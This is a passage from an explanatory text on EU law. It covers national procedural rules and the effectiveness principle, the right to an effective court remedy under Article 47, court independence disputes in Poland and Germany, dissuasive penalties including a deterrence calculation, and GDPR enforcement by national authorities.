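3. Identify the principle behind the rule, such as legal certainty, the rights of the defence or the proper conduct of the case.
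4. Decide whether that principle justifies the obstacle in the circumstances.

The Court's formula covers the first three steps and requires only that judges take such principles "into consideration". *National Courts' Obligation to Apply Community Law Ex Officio* (Engström, 2008) adds the fourth step, in which judges look at whether the rule has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it in the case at hand.

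The method led to the opposite result in the European Court of Justice's *Peterbroeck, Van Campenhout & Cie SCS v Belgian State* (1995). Peterbroeck, a Belgian partnership, represented a Dutch company that had earned 6,749,112 Belgian francs from the partnership in 1974. Belgium taxed this income at 44.9 percent, while a Belgian company would have paid at most 42 percent, a difference of about 196,000 francs. Peterbroeck complained to the regional tax director, lost, and appealed to the Brussels Court of Appeal in 1979. It first raised the argument there that the higher rate breached the freedom of companies to establish themselves in another member state.

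Belgian law allowed taxpayers to add new arguments on appeal for 60 days after the director filed a certified copy of the decision and the case documents. Peterbroeck missed this deadline. The Court of Appeal believed the rule also prevented the judges from raising the point themselves.

The deadline therefore restricted the court as well as the taxpayer. The Court of Justice said that 60 days was not objectionable in itself, then examined the procedure as a whole. Because the tax director was an official, the Court of Appeal was the first body that could refer a question to the Court of Justice. The 60 days had run out before the Court of Appeal held its hearing, and it seemed that no later court could raise the point either. Belgian judges could therefore examine the tax under EU law only if the taxpayer had raised the argument in time.

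The Court dealt with the remaining steps in a single sentence, saying that legal certainty and the proper conduct of procedure did not appear to justify the restriction. It never explained why a state should have less certainty about a tax bill than a pension fund has about its membership rules. The result is still defensible, because the physiotherapists had already been before ordinary courts and their argument needed new facts, while Peterbroeck's needed only a comparison of two tax rates. But the Belgian government could fairly complain that Peterbroeck had also had a chance to make its argument, in the 60 days it was allowed.

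*Van der Weerd* (2007) later confined *Peterbroeck* to its unusual facts. Dutch farmers were challenging orders to slaughter livestock during a foot-and-mouth outbreak and had failed to raise arguments based on an EU directive. According to Heinze's summary, judges generally have no duty to raise an EU rule, however important, if the parties had a genuine opportunity to raise it themselves.

### Final judgments

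Legal certainty matters most once a decision is final. In *Kapferer* (2006), an Austrian consumer sued a German mail-order company that had told her she had won a prize of about €3,900. The first court decided that it had jurisdiction but rejected her claim. She appealed the rejection, but the company did not appeal the ruling on jurisdiction, so that ruling became final. The appeal court suspected that the ruling was wrong under EU law. The Court of Justice held that national judges need not reopen a decision that is final under domestic procedure, even to correct a breach of EU law.

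*Lucchini* (2007) is an exception. An Italian steelmaker had applied for a subsidy, which the Commission declared illegal in 1990. The company still won a judgment in Rome ordering the state to pay, and the judges did not mention the Commission's decision. The judgment became final and the ministry paid. When the ministry later demanded the money back, the company relied on the judgment, but the Court of Justice held that Italy's rule on final judgments could not prevent recovery.

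The difference lies mainly in who had the power to decide. The Austrian court may have misapplied a rule it was entitled to apply, whereas only the Commission could decide whether the Italian subsidy was compatible with EU law. Prechal and Widdershoven place *Lucchini* among the cases based on primacy, which also explains why the Court did not weigh legal certainty as it had in *Kapferer*. If the Court had ruled otherwise, a government and a favoured company could have used a friendly or careless lawsuit to make an illegal subsidy permanent.

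The Court returned to the balancing method in *Olimpiclub* (2009). Italian tax inspectors suspected that a company had lent its sports complex to an affiliated club to avoid VAT. Earlier judgments about other tax years had found the arrangement genuine, and Italian courts treated those findings as binding for the years in dispute. The Court left the earlier judgments in place but held that extending them to new tax years went too far, because a mistake about EU tax law would then recur every year and nobody could correct it.

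### Consumer contracts

The Court has been much less willing to defer to national procedural rules in consumer cases. In *Océano* (2000), two Spanish publishers sued customers who had stopped paying for encyclopaedias. They sued in Barcelona, where they had their business, because a clause in the small print said so. None of the customers lived there. The judge asked the Court whether he could refuse to apply the clause even though no customer had challenged it.

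The Court of Justice said that a judge could examine whether a term is unfair even if the consumer had not contested it. Under an EU directive, unfair terms do not bind consumers, but someone who owes a small sum may not know this or may find that a lawyer costs more than the debt. A seller could therefore enforce an unfair term because nobody turned up to contest it. In *Pannon* (2009) the Court made this examination a duty when the judge has the necessary facts. According to Engström, the general reasoning is that the parties' freedom to run their own case matters less when one of them is much weaker.

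*Aziz* (2013) shows how two procedures that each look reasonable can together defeat a right. Mohamed Aziz borrowed €138,000 from a Spanish savings bank in 2007, with his family home near Barcelona as security, and fell behind on repayments in 2008. He could not argue in the proceedings to seize the home that his loan terms were unfair. He could argue this in a separate action, but the judge there could not halt the seizure. By the time that judge considered the terms, the bank had already taken the home for half its valuation.

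The Court held that this breached the principle of effectiveness, because a homeowner who later proved a term unfair could receive only money. Spain changed its law within two months. For seizures already under way, it gave homeowners one month from the new law's publication to object. In 2015 the Court found that inadequate too, because many of them would not learn of the deadline in time.

Even consumers have to take some action. In *Asturcom* (2009), a Spanish woman did not take part in an arbitration over a €669.60 mobile phone debt or challenge the result within the two months allowed. The Court held that effectiveness did not require the judge to make up for her complete inaction. Only equivalence could still help her, and only if Spanish judges could raise comparable domestic rules at that stage.

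### The case against balancing

One of Engström's two complaints about the method is that nobody can predict the outcome. Earlier cases had suggested that administrative courts should raise EU law themselves, but the Court ruled the other way in *Van der Weerd*, and Engström concluded that looking for trends was futile. The Court had warned in 2002 that its rulings on procedure could not be "applied mechanically in fields other than those in which they were made". A national judge must therefore either guess or refer another question to the Court. Heinze adds that the Court has often just repeated the general test and left the national court to apply it.

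Engström also objects that balancing lets judges remake choices that belong to legislatures. A parliament that sets a short deadline or allows quick repossession has already weighed certainty and cost against the interests of claimants. The Court weighs them again, usually on the facts of one claimant's case. Some scholars, including Andrea Biondi, have therefore urged the Court to leave such choices to the states.

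A better rule is hard to find. If the Court accepted every time limit of reasonable length, it would have to accept one that expired before the claimant could know of the breach, or while an employer was lying to her, as in *Levez*. A government could then design procedures to defeat EU claims and defend them by citing the number of days allowed. If EU law instead overrode every procedural obstacle, no tax bill or judgment would ever be final, and little would remain of national procedure. To avoid both outcomes, someone has to look at how the rule works in practice.

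This reply justifies having a flexible test, but it doesn't excuse the Court's thin reasoning in *Peterbroeck* or its sharp change of approach after *Emmott*. Legislation can also remove much of the uncertainty in a particular field. In 2014, eight years after *Manfredi* and 31 years after *San Giorgio*, the EU adopted a directive on compensation for breaches of competition law. It gives national judges written rules on time limits and the burden of proof. Victims now have at least five years to sue, and the period cannot begin until the breach has ended and they know, or should know, the essential facts. A company that says its customer passed an overcharge on to others must prove it.

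## The right to an effective court remedy

The cases so far limit the obstacles that national procedure may put in a claimant's way. They do little to help a claimant who sues in time and with the right evidence if the judge is not allowed to question a statute or a minister can end the case by signing a certificate. In 1978 the Court of Justice began to require that national courts have certain powers, even where national law withholds them.

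### Setting aside and suspending statutes

The inspection fees at issue in the Court of Justice's *Amministrazione delle Finanze dello Stato v Simmenthal S.p.A* (1978) came to only 581,480 lire. By the hearing in January 1978, Italy had abolished the fees and its Constitutional Court had struck down the statute they were based on, so the Italian government said the question no longer needed an answer. The government also accepted that Community law prevailed over Italian statutes, and objected only that each state's constitution should decide who enforces that rule.

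The Court answered the question anyway. It held that making the judge wait for the Constitutional Court breached Community law, even if the delay was temporary. It reasoned in part that a preliminary reference would lose much of its value if the judge who asked the question could not apply the answer. A magistrate in the town of Susa now had a power that Italy had reserved for its Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court accepted this in 1984, but kept the right to defend the constitution's basic principles against Community law.

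*Factortame* (1990) added the power to grant temporary relief before a case is decided. Companies with mostly Spanish owners had registered fishing boats in Britain and fished under British quotas. The Merchant Shipping Act 1988 made registration depend on the owners' nationality and residence. The companies argued that this breached Community law, but a ruling from the Court of Justice in Luxembourg would take about two years, and they expected to be bankrupt by then. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that English law gave it no power to suspend an Act of Parliament or to issue an interim injunction against the Crown.

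The Court of Justice held that a national judge must set aside such a rule if it is the only thing preventing interim relief. The House of Lords then ordered the government not to enforce the residence and nationality conditions against the companies. In 1991 the Court of Justice confirmed that the conditions were unlawful. Interim relief matters most when a final judgment would come too late to undo the harm, as it would if a developer had already published a dangerous model's weights.

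### A minister's certificate

Marguerite Johnston served in the full-time reserve of the Royal Ulster Constabulary, Northern Ireland's police force. In 1980 the Chief Constable refused to renew her contract because he had decided that women should not carry guns. She complained of sex discrimination to an industrial tribunal, and a minister certified that the refusal served national security and public safety. The legislation made that certificate conclusive evidence of the refusal's purpose, so the tribunal had nothing left to decide.

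In *Johnston v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1986), the Court held that a state cannot use such a certificate to exclude judicial review. It also refused to read a general public-safety exception into the treaty. But it accepted that where assassinations were frequent, a state might be able to justify reserving armed police work for men, provided that judges could examine the reasons and check that the restriction was proportionate. Advocate General Marco Darmon had likewise argued in the Court of Justice's *Opinion of Mr Advocate General* (1986) that public order could change the scope of judicial review but could not remove the right to a judge's decision.

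The ruling protected people only where Community law applied. Northern Ireland used similar certificates in cases of religious discrimination, which Community law did not yet cover. In *Tinnelly* (1998, published on BAILII), the European Court of Human Rights considered the complaint of a contractor whose case had failed because the domestic judge could not examine the basis for the certificate.

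The directive on equal treatment already gave victims a right to go to court, so the Court could have decided *Johnston* on that basis alone. Instead, it described judicial review as a general principle, which it found in the member states' constitutional traditions and in the European Convention on Human Rights. Prechal and Widdershoven consider this step crucial because it let the Court require judicial review in fields where no directive mentioned it. In *Heylens* (1987), for example, the Court held that a Belgian football trainer must be able to challenge France's refusal to recognise his diploma and learn the reasons for it.

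Lawyers call this principle effective judicial protection. Two binding EU provisions have set it out since December 2009. Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone whose EU rights have been violated the right to an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal. It also guarantees a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time, and legal aid where needed for effective access to justice. Article 19(1) of the Treaty on European Union requires member states to provide "remedies sufficient to ensure effective legal protection" in the fields that EU law covers.

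### New actions and legal aid

Unibet, an online betting company, bought advertising space in the Swedish media in 2003. Sweden prohibited the promotion of foreign gambling, and its authorities took action against the media companies but not against Unibet. The company wanted a declaration that the ban breached its freedom to provide services. Swedish law did not allow a lawsuit solely to obtain such a declaration, since a judge could review a statute only when deciding another claim.

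In *Unibet* (2007), the Court did not require Sweden to create a direct action against statutes, because Unibet could already get a judge to examine the advertising ban. It could sue for damages, or it could ask the government for permission to advertise and challenge a refusal. If Unibet's only option had been to break the law and raise its argument as a defendant, Sweden would have failed to protect Unibet's rights. Widdershoven (2019), in *National Procedural Autonomy and General EU Law Limits*, therefore reads the judgment as requiring a state to provide a direct action against a statute if its law offers no equivalent and effective way to challenge the statute indirectly.

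In *DEB* (2010), the German energy trader DEB wanted to sue Germany over its late implementation of EU gas directives, which it blamed for about €3.7 billion in lost profits. DEB had no income or assets and could not pay the €274,368 in court fees due in advance. German law gave companies legal aid only if abandoning the case would harm the public interest, and the German judges doubted that a company with no staff or creditors met this condition.

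They asked whether the rule made DEB's claim excessively difficult to bring. The Court reformulated the question under Article 47 and, as Widdershoven notes, relied heavily on the European Court of Human Rights' rulings on legal aid. It held that companies can in principle qualify for that aid. The national judge has to consider the case's prospects, what is at stake, how complicated the law is and how far the costs would prevent the company from suing. The judge may also ask whether the company's shareholders could pay. This limit is sensible because investors could otherwise put a speculative claim into an empty company and have the state fund the lawsuit.

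### What a secret case must reveal

*Johnston* left open how much a government could hide from the person suing it. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived lawfully in Britain with his British wife from 1990 to 2005. In 2006 the British government refused to let him return because it considered him a threat to public security.

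ZZ appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court that can hear secret evidence. Two special advocates, lawyers with access to the secret material, represented him in the closed hearings. Once they had seen that material, they needed the Commission's permission to discuss the case with him. The Commission concluded that he had been involved in terrorist activities in 1995 and 1996. It accepted some of his evidence about stays in Italy and Belgium, but gave its reasons for rejecting his denials only in a closed judgment. The Commission admitted in its open judgment that he had learned "little of the case against" him.

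The Court of Justice set out what a national court must do when a government withholds information in such a case:

1. See everything. The judge must be able to examine all the grounds for the decision and all the evidence behind them.
2. Test the need for secrecy. The government has to prove that disclosure would harm state security, and the judge may not presume that it would.
3. Disregard what the government hides without good reason. If it still refuses to disclose the material, the judge decides the case on the open material alone.
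4. Tell the person the essence of the grounds, even if secrecy is justified.
5. Take account of the remaining secrecy. The judge must consider whether evidence that the person could not answer deserves less weight.

The fourth step is the minimum. The state must disclose the essence of the grounds, even when it keeps evidence secret because disclosure may expose an informant or an investigative method. WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) reports that when the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal read the ruling the same way and held that the need to protect confidential evidence could never justify withholding the essence.

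Neither court defined "essence" precisely. Reneman (2014), in *Expulsion of EU Citizens on the Basis of Secret Information*, compares it with the standard in *A and others v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about the indefinite detention of terrorism suspects. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights required allegations specific enough for a suspect to answer them and give useful instructions to a special advocate. The government failed to meet this standard when it showed some of the detainees evidence that they had raised money but withheld the alleged link to terrorism. The European Court of Human Rights has required less in deportation cases. Reneman concludes that EU law may now give migrants considerably more protection than the Convention, but she warns that the Court of Justice might accept less disclosure where a decision has milder consequences.

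The strongest objection is that disclosing the essence can identify a source, for instance if only two people attended a meeting. A government may then have to choose between exposing an informant and losing the case, and the Court made no exception for this. The rule still seems right, because a special advocate cannot rebut an allegation about a meeting without asking the client where he was that day.

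Hungary has since tested the rule several times. According to ELENA Forum's *Asylum seekers must be able to effectively express their views*, a refugee there could obtain permission to see classified information but could not use it in the proceedings. The Court rejected this restriction in *GM* (2022). Agence Europe's *Withdrawal of refugee status, CJEU finds that EU law precludes Hungarian rules* reports that the Court also held that a state cannot make its asylum authority rely on a security agency's unreasoned opinion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Citizenship of the European Union* (2024) announced a similar ruling for two foreigners raising Hungarian children. Under that judgment, judges need not have the power to declassify documents, but they must be able to draw conclusions from a government's refusal to disclose them.

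Companies can benefit too. In *protectus* (2024), a Slovak firm had lost its security clearance because of classified information it could not see. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm had to be told the essence of the grounds for that decision.

### Article 47 against the *Rewe* test

Under the *Rewe* test, a state can usually defend a procedural rule by citing a principle such as legal certainty. Article 47 is stricter because the state must meet the Charter's general conditions for restricting a right. The restriction must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, leave the core of the right intact, and be suitable, necessary and proportionate in the particular case.

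Widdershoven argues that Article 47 is gradually displacing *Rewe* effectiveness. He attributes this mainly to the Charter's requirement that rights it shares with the European Convention have the same meaning in both. The European Court of Human Rights has no equivalent of the *Rewe* test, so the two courts can coordinate more easily if the Court of Justice uses Article 47. As a rule of thumb, he expects the Court of Justice to use Article 47 whenever the European Court of Human Rights would treat the issue as one of fair trial.

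The choice matters most when national law lacks a power or remedy, because effective judicial protection can require a state to create one. It also affects how closely judges examine decisions. In *Upjohn* (1999), the maker of a sleeping pill wanted British judges to reassess the regulator's decision to withdraw its licence. The Court applied *Rewe* and accepted Britain's very limited review. In *Egenberger* (2018), it applied Article 47 to a German woman's claim that a Protestant organisation had rejected her for a job because she belonged to no church. German constitutional case law let judges check only whether the church's religious requirement was plausible. The Court told them to establish whether the job really required church membership.

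Article 47 does not always lead to closer scrutiny. In *Berlioz* (2017), a case about one tax authority's request for information from another, the Court told national judges to check only that the information was not "manifestly devoid of any foreseeable relevance". Widdershoven observes that this ruled out stricter review even in states whose courts would otherwise have applied it.

For ordinary deadlines, the two tests will often give the same result, since he thinks a one-month limit generally satisfies Article 47. He also thinks the Court could have decided *San Giorgio* and *Boiron* the same way under either test. *Unitrading* (2014) is less clear. A garlic importer could not examine the data behind a laboratory's finding that its garlic came from China, and the Court mainly applied the tests of effectiveness and equivalence. It let customs officials use the finding if the importer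 had a real chance to contest it. That seems more lenient than *ZZ*, but the importer knew what it was accused of, so the different test may not explain the result.

*Rewe* will probably still apply in some areas. Widdershoven expects the Court to keep using it to decide whether judges must raise EU law unprompted, when they must reopen final decisions and how much compensation a claimant should receive. Equivalence also remains useful, because a deadline that satisfies Article 47 may still be shorter than the deadline for domestic claims.

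### When national courts resist

These rights depend mainly on national judges for enforcement. The Court of Justice cannot suspend a national statute in a preliminary reference, and it can answer only the questions that national judges refer to it. If a government controls those judges, or they reject the Court's authority, the doctrine loses its main means of enforcement.

Article 19(1) gave the Court a way to address government control of courts. In a 2018 ruling on a temporary pay cut for Portuguese judges, the Court found no breach but held that the article protects the independence of any court that might have to apply EU law. Article 47, by contrast, applies only when a particular case falls within EU law.

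Poland soon tested this. A law that took effect in April 2018 lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, threatening to remove about a third of them. The Court of Justice suspended the law that October, Poland reinstated the judges, and in 2019 the Court found a breach of Article 19(1). Poland resisted the Court much harder over a new Disciplinary Chamber that could suspend judges. A judicial council selected the Chamber's members, and parliament now chose the judges who sat on that council. When Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, tried to find out who had backed the candidates for the council, the Chamber suspended him and cut his pay by 40 percent.

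On 14 July 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the Chamber's work. The same day, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that such orders were unconstitutional. In October, at the request of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki, the Tribunal also declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution, including Article 19(1) as the Court had interpreted it. The Court then began fining Poland €1 million a day, and Poland abolished the Chamber in 2022. A new government took office in December 2023 and accepted the Court's rulings, but President Andrzej Duda blocked its first attempt to reform the judicial council. In December 2025 the Court held that the Tribunal's 2021 decisions had breached EU law and that the Tribunal itself was not an independent court.

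The German challenge came from judges whose independence nobody seriously questioned. In 2018 the Court of Justice had upheld the European Central Bank's (ECB) government bond-buying programme, worth more than €2 trillion. On 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court called that judgment incomprehensible and refused to follow it. It said the ECB had not shown that the programme's economic side effects were proportionate to its aims. The German central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed this within three months. Morawiecki praised the ruling as one of the most important in the EU's history.

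The immediate dispute ended quietly. The European Central Bank released documents explaining its assessment, the German parliament found them sufficient, and in 2021 the German constitutional court rejected an attempt to have its ruling enforced. The Commission had meanwhile opened infringement proceedings against Germany for disregarding the primacy of EU law. It closed them in December 2021, after the German government formally recognised that primacy and promised to use all available means to prevent a repetition. Those means are limited, because the government cannot tell the court how to decide a case.

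## Penalties that deter and the duty to enforce

A right to sue is of little use when nobody knows about a breach, or when each person's harm is too small to justify a lawsuit. Compliance then depends on public authorities and the penalties they can impose. The Court of Justice set an early minimum standard for penalties in a case about two job applications.

### Compensation of 7.20 marks

In January 1982 Sabine von Colson and Elisabeth Kamann applied for two social-work posts at a men's prison in North Rhine-Westphalia. The prison's social workers ranked them first and second of five applicants. The governor told them that prisoners could easily manipulate young women, and the state gave both posts to men. The labour court in Hamm found sex discrimination. But the German statute seemed to compensate rejected applicants only for the cost of applying, which for von Colson meant 7.20 marks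 in travel expenses.

In *von Colson and Kamann v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1984), the women who sued wanted the state to hire them. The Court of Justice held that the equal treatment directive did not require this, because it let each member state choose its own sanction. But a member state that chose compensation had to make it adequate to the damage and large enough to deter employers, and repaying travel costs was neither. The directive was too imprecise about sanctions for the women to claim a specific sum under it. The German courts still had to interpret their own law, as far as it allowed, to achieve the directive's purpose.

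They did so that September. ArbG Hamm's *6 Monate Lohn statt Porto* ("six months' pay instead of postage", 1984) reports that the labour court awarded each woman 21,000 marks, almost 3,000 times von Colson's travel costs. The judges admitted that the German legislature had meant to exclude such damages. They set the maximum at six months' pay, partly because employees gained protection against dismissal after six months, and awarded the full amount because the discrimination was especially serious.

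Germany later capped this kind of compensation at three months' pay. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted the cap for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, but not for those who would have.

### Greek maize

Von Colson and Kamann had a reason to sue, but when someone evades an import levy, the loss falls on a public budget and individuals have little reason to go to court. In 1986 the European Commission investigated two shiploads of maize that had entered Belgium as Greek produce. It concluded that the maize came from Yugoslavia, which was outside the Community, and that nobody had paid the levy. *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro* (Tesauro, 1989) describes how 11,000 tonnes travelled by rail to the port of Salonica and were loaded onto the *Flamingo* with Greek certificates.

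Greece withheld some documents from the investigators and answered their questions vaguely. It said it had to await the outcome of a judicial inquiry. When the Commission sued, Greece did not file a defence, and the Court gave judgment by default for only the second time in its history.

One of the Commission's complaints was that Greece had not begun proper criminal or disciplinary proceedings against the people responsible. Community law did not specify a penalty for the fraud. In *Commission v Greece* (1989), the Court held that a state may choose the penalty in such a case, within limits:

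- It must punish breaches of Community law under conditions similar to those for comparable breaches of national law.
- In any event, the penalty must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".
- The authorities must pursue these breaches as diligently as they pursue breaches of national law.

The first and last requirements apply the principle of equivalence to penalties and to the officials who impose them, while the second sets a minimum standard. Heinze sees that minimum as part of the same broad doctrine as the *Rewe* test and the right to a court in *Johnston*. EU legislators have since copied the phrase into many statutes, including the AI Act. It also appears in the OECD's anti-bribery convention.

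A penalty is effective if the authorities can impose it in practice and it secures compliance with the rule. A long prison sentence in the criminal code is ineffective if investigations usually outlast the time limit for prosecution.

A proportionate penalty fits the seriousness of the breach and is no harsher than necessary. In *Urbán* (2012), Hungary imposed a flat fine of 100,000 forints for any breach of the rules on lorry drivers' record sheets. The Court found this disproportionate because a driver who left one figure off one sheet faced the same fine as one who committed a serious breach.

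A dissuasive penalty makes the breach unprofitable. *LCL Le Crédit Lyonnais* (2014) concerned the French penalty for lenders that failed to check whether a borrower could afford a loan. They lost the interest agreed in the contract but could still claim interest at the statutory rate, which rose by five percentage points two months after a judgment. The Court told the French judge to compare what the lender would have earned by obeying the law with what it would receive after the penalty, and to treat the penalty as not dissuasive if the difference was small.

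### The deterrence condition

The comparison in *LCL* assumes that the lender gets caught. The economist Gary Becker analysed the more general problem in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). For a company that cares only about its expected profit, a penalty deters if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the authority detects the breach and successfully imposes the penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is the gain from the breach.

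Suppose a developer can earn an extra €40 million by skipping a mandatory test and releasing a model three months early, and the authority catches one such breach in five. To deter the breach, the fine must exceed €200 million, because a one-in-five chance of a €200 million fine amounts to an expected penalty of €40 million. If the law caps fines at €30 million, the expected penalty is only €6 million, and the developer can expect to gain €34 million. Hiring more inspectors would not solve the problem, because even a developer certain to be caught would keep €10 million. With a cap of €100 million, the authority would have to catch more than two breaches in five.

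Delay weakens the penalty further. If the developer discounts future money at 10 percent a year and pays five years after skipping the test, a €200 million fine is equivalent to an immediate fine of about €124 million. The delayed fine would have to be about €322 million to deter as much as an immediate one of €200 million.

A fine equal to the company's gain would deter only a company that expected to be caught every time, though a judge may think a fine of five times the gain disproportionate. A better objection is that the authority seldom knows the company's gain or its chance of being caught. The condition also leaves out other costs of getting caught, such as lost customers, and it fails for a company that cannot pay. An order to withdraw the product can then work better than a fine because it takes away part of the gain.

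Many EU laws tie the maximum fine to a company's turnover. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This prevents large companies from treating the maximum as a minor expense, but turnover is a poor measure of what a company gained from breaking the law. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could make €40 million from a breach and face a maximum fine of €20 million.

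### When inaction is a breach

Even a large maximum fine has no effect if the authorities never impose it. The Court dealt with inaction by the authorities in *Commission v France* (1997). For more than a decade, French farmers had stopped lorries carrying produce from other member states, destroyed the loads and threatened shops that sold imports. In 1993 they particularly targeted Spanish strawberries. The police sometimes stayed away despite warnings, or stood by when they far outnumbered the farmers. Prosecutors identified very few of the culprits, although television crews had filmed some of them with their faces uncovered.

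The farmers were private individuals, and the treaty's rules on free movement of goods bind states. The Court nevertheless found France in breach because it had "manifestly and persistently" failed to take adequate measures against the attacks. A state can choose how to keep order, and fear of worse violence may excuse the police for not acting on a particular day, but it did not excuse years of inaction. France had compensated some of the victims, but the Court said this did not discharge France's duty to protect trade.

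A state may have a good reason not to intervene. In *Schmidberger* (2003), Austria let environmental protesters block the Brenner motorway for almost 30 hours. The Court accepted this because Austria was respecting freedom of assembly, the protest was a single event, and the authorities had worked to limit the disruption. Many failures to enforce fall between these two cases, and the standard in the French case leaves a government plenty of room to under-enforce a rule as long as it does something.

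### Champagne and the limits of correction

In Italy, prosecutors were active but had too little time under the law. *Taricco and Others* (2015), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned seven people accused of evading several million euros in VAT through a fraud involving champagne. Shell companies allegedly issued invoices for sales that never took place and failed to pay the VAT, while a company called Planet deducted that VAT from its own tax bill.

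The time limit was six years for most of the accused and seven for the organisers. Procedural steps such as scheduling a preliminary hearing restarted this period but could extend the total by only a quarter, to seven and a half years or eight years and nine months. The judge in Cuneo expected every charge to lapse before a final judgment. He told the Court that impunity was normal in Italian tax fraud cases because the investigations are complex.

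Part of the EU's budget comes from VAT, and the EU treaties require states to deter fraud against that budget. The Court held that Italy's rule breached this duty if it prevented effective and dissuasive penalties in "a significant number of cases" of serious fraud, or if Italy allowed more time to prosecute comparable fraud against its own budget. In either case, Italian judges had to disregard the rule and continue the trials.

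Italy's Constitutional Court objected because the Italian constitution allows punishment only under a law in force at the time of the act, and Italian law treats criminal time limits as part of the law that defines the offence. The defendants could not have known when they acted that a judge would set the limit aside. The Constitutional Court also complained that "a significant number of cases" was too vague to guide a criminal judge. It sent the question back to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which recounts this in *Criminal proceedings against M.A.S. and M.B* (2017).

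The Court of Justice repeated that states must punish serious VAT fraud effectively, but it gave way on time limits. It held that national judges need not disregard a time limit if doing so would conflict with the principle that the law must define offences and penalties in advance. This applies even if the breach of EU law then continues, according to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The obligation to protect the financial interests of the EU* (2017). In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled out any use of the *Taricco* rule in Italy.

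The second ruling was right, since defendants should not lose a legal protection because their government legislated badly. But it means judges may be unable to repair a weak criminal statute after someone commits the offence, whereas they could disregard a statute in *Simmenthal* and increase the compensation in *von Colson*. The legislature has to set adequate time limits beforehand.

### One data protection law, many authorities

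Data protection tests national enforcement on a larger scale, because the GDPR sets the same rules and maximum fines throughout the EU but relies on national authorities to apply them. A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, in the state where it has its main EU establishment. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A typical cross-border complaint proceeds as follows:

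1. A person complains to the authority at home, which passes the case to the lead authority.
2. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
3. They have four weeks to object.
4. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision and any fine.

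This arrangement saves companies from 27 separate investigations. It also gives one country's budget, staff and procedural law great influence over the rights of people in all the others.

The disputes over Ireland concern both how quickly it enforces the GDPR and how heavily it fines. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints about how Facebook and Instagram justified processing personal data. The Irish authority took more than three years to circulate a draft decision on Facebook, in which it largely accepted Meta's legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. The Board rejected that argument in December 2022, and Ireland then fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram.

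The gap was wider in other cases. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp up to €50 million, but after the Board intervened in 2021 the fine was €225 million. Ireland had proposed no fine at all for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. The Board insisted on one, and in May 2023 Ireland imposed €1.2 billion, then the largest GDPR fine. The Irish authority also challenged the Board's power to order it to investigate further, and lost in court in January 2025.

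Critics point out that Ireland depends on these companies for jobs and tax revenue. That gives it a motive for leniency but does not prove it was lenient, and the cases were large and legally new. By January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper, Ireland had imposed about €3.5 billion of the €5.88 billion in GDPR fines across Europe. Its large share is weaker evidence of strict enforcement than it seems, because so many of the largest companies are based there and the Board had forced up several of the biggest fines. Most of the large companies appealed, and by early 2026 Ireland had collected less than 1 percent of the fines it had imposed.

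The problem extends beyond Ireland. In January 2025 noyb calculated from official statistics that authorities had imposed a fine in only 1.3 percent of their cases between 2018 and 2023. The rate ranged from under 0.1 percent in the Netherlands to almost 7 percent in Slovakia. These figures don't measure p in the deterrence condition, because many complaints are unfounded or end in a voluntary correction, and many breaches never lead to a complaint. But differences this large are hard to explain by companies' behaviour alone.

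### May an authority decide not to punish?

An authority that fines few companies may have good reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Personal data protection* (2024) summarises a case about a German savings bank whose employee had repeatedly looked up a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, obtained her written assurance that she had not copied or shared the data, and reported the breach to the authority in Hesse. It did not tell the customer, who found out by chance and complained. When the authority decided not to act against the bank, he asked a court to order it to act, arguing that it should have fined the bank.

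The Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024) gives authorities some discretion but makes inaction the exception. An authority that finds a breach must use its powers if doing so is appropriate, necessary and proportionate to correct the problem and fully enforce the GDPR. It may hold back if the company has already ended the breach and taken steps to prevent another, as long as holding back does not undermine strong enforcement. A complainant has no right to demand a fine, but can have a court fully review the authority's decision.

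This seems a sensible rule for a single case. If authorities always punished companies that reported themselves, fewer would do so, and p would fall. But reviewing individual decisions is a poor way to detect a general policy of leniency. Each decision not to fine may look reasonable even if the authority hardly ever fines anyone, and a judge sees a decision only if someone pays for a lawsuit. The customer in Hesse waited more than four years from his complaint to the Luxembourg ruling, and the German court still had to decide his case.

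### Common deadlines from 2027

The EU has responded to the cross-border delays by legislating on procedure. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains that differences between national procedural rules had hampered the lead-authority system. *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation on 26 November 2025. It came into force in January 2026, but according to Arthur Cox (2025), authorities will not have to apply it until 2 April 2027.

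Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way* sets out the main changes, as they stood before final approval. A complaint has to meet the same conditions in every member state. The complainant and the company both have a right to be heard and to see provisional findings. Authorities must finish an investigation within 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Under a simpler form of cooperation, they have 12 months. Ireland took more than 40 months just to produce its draft decision on Facebook.

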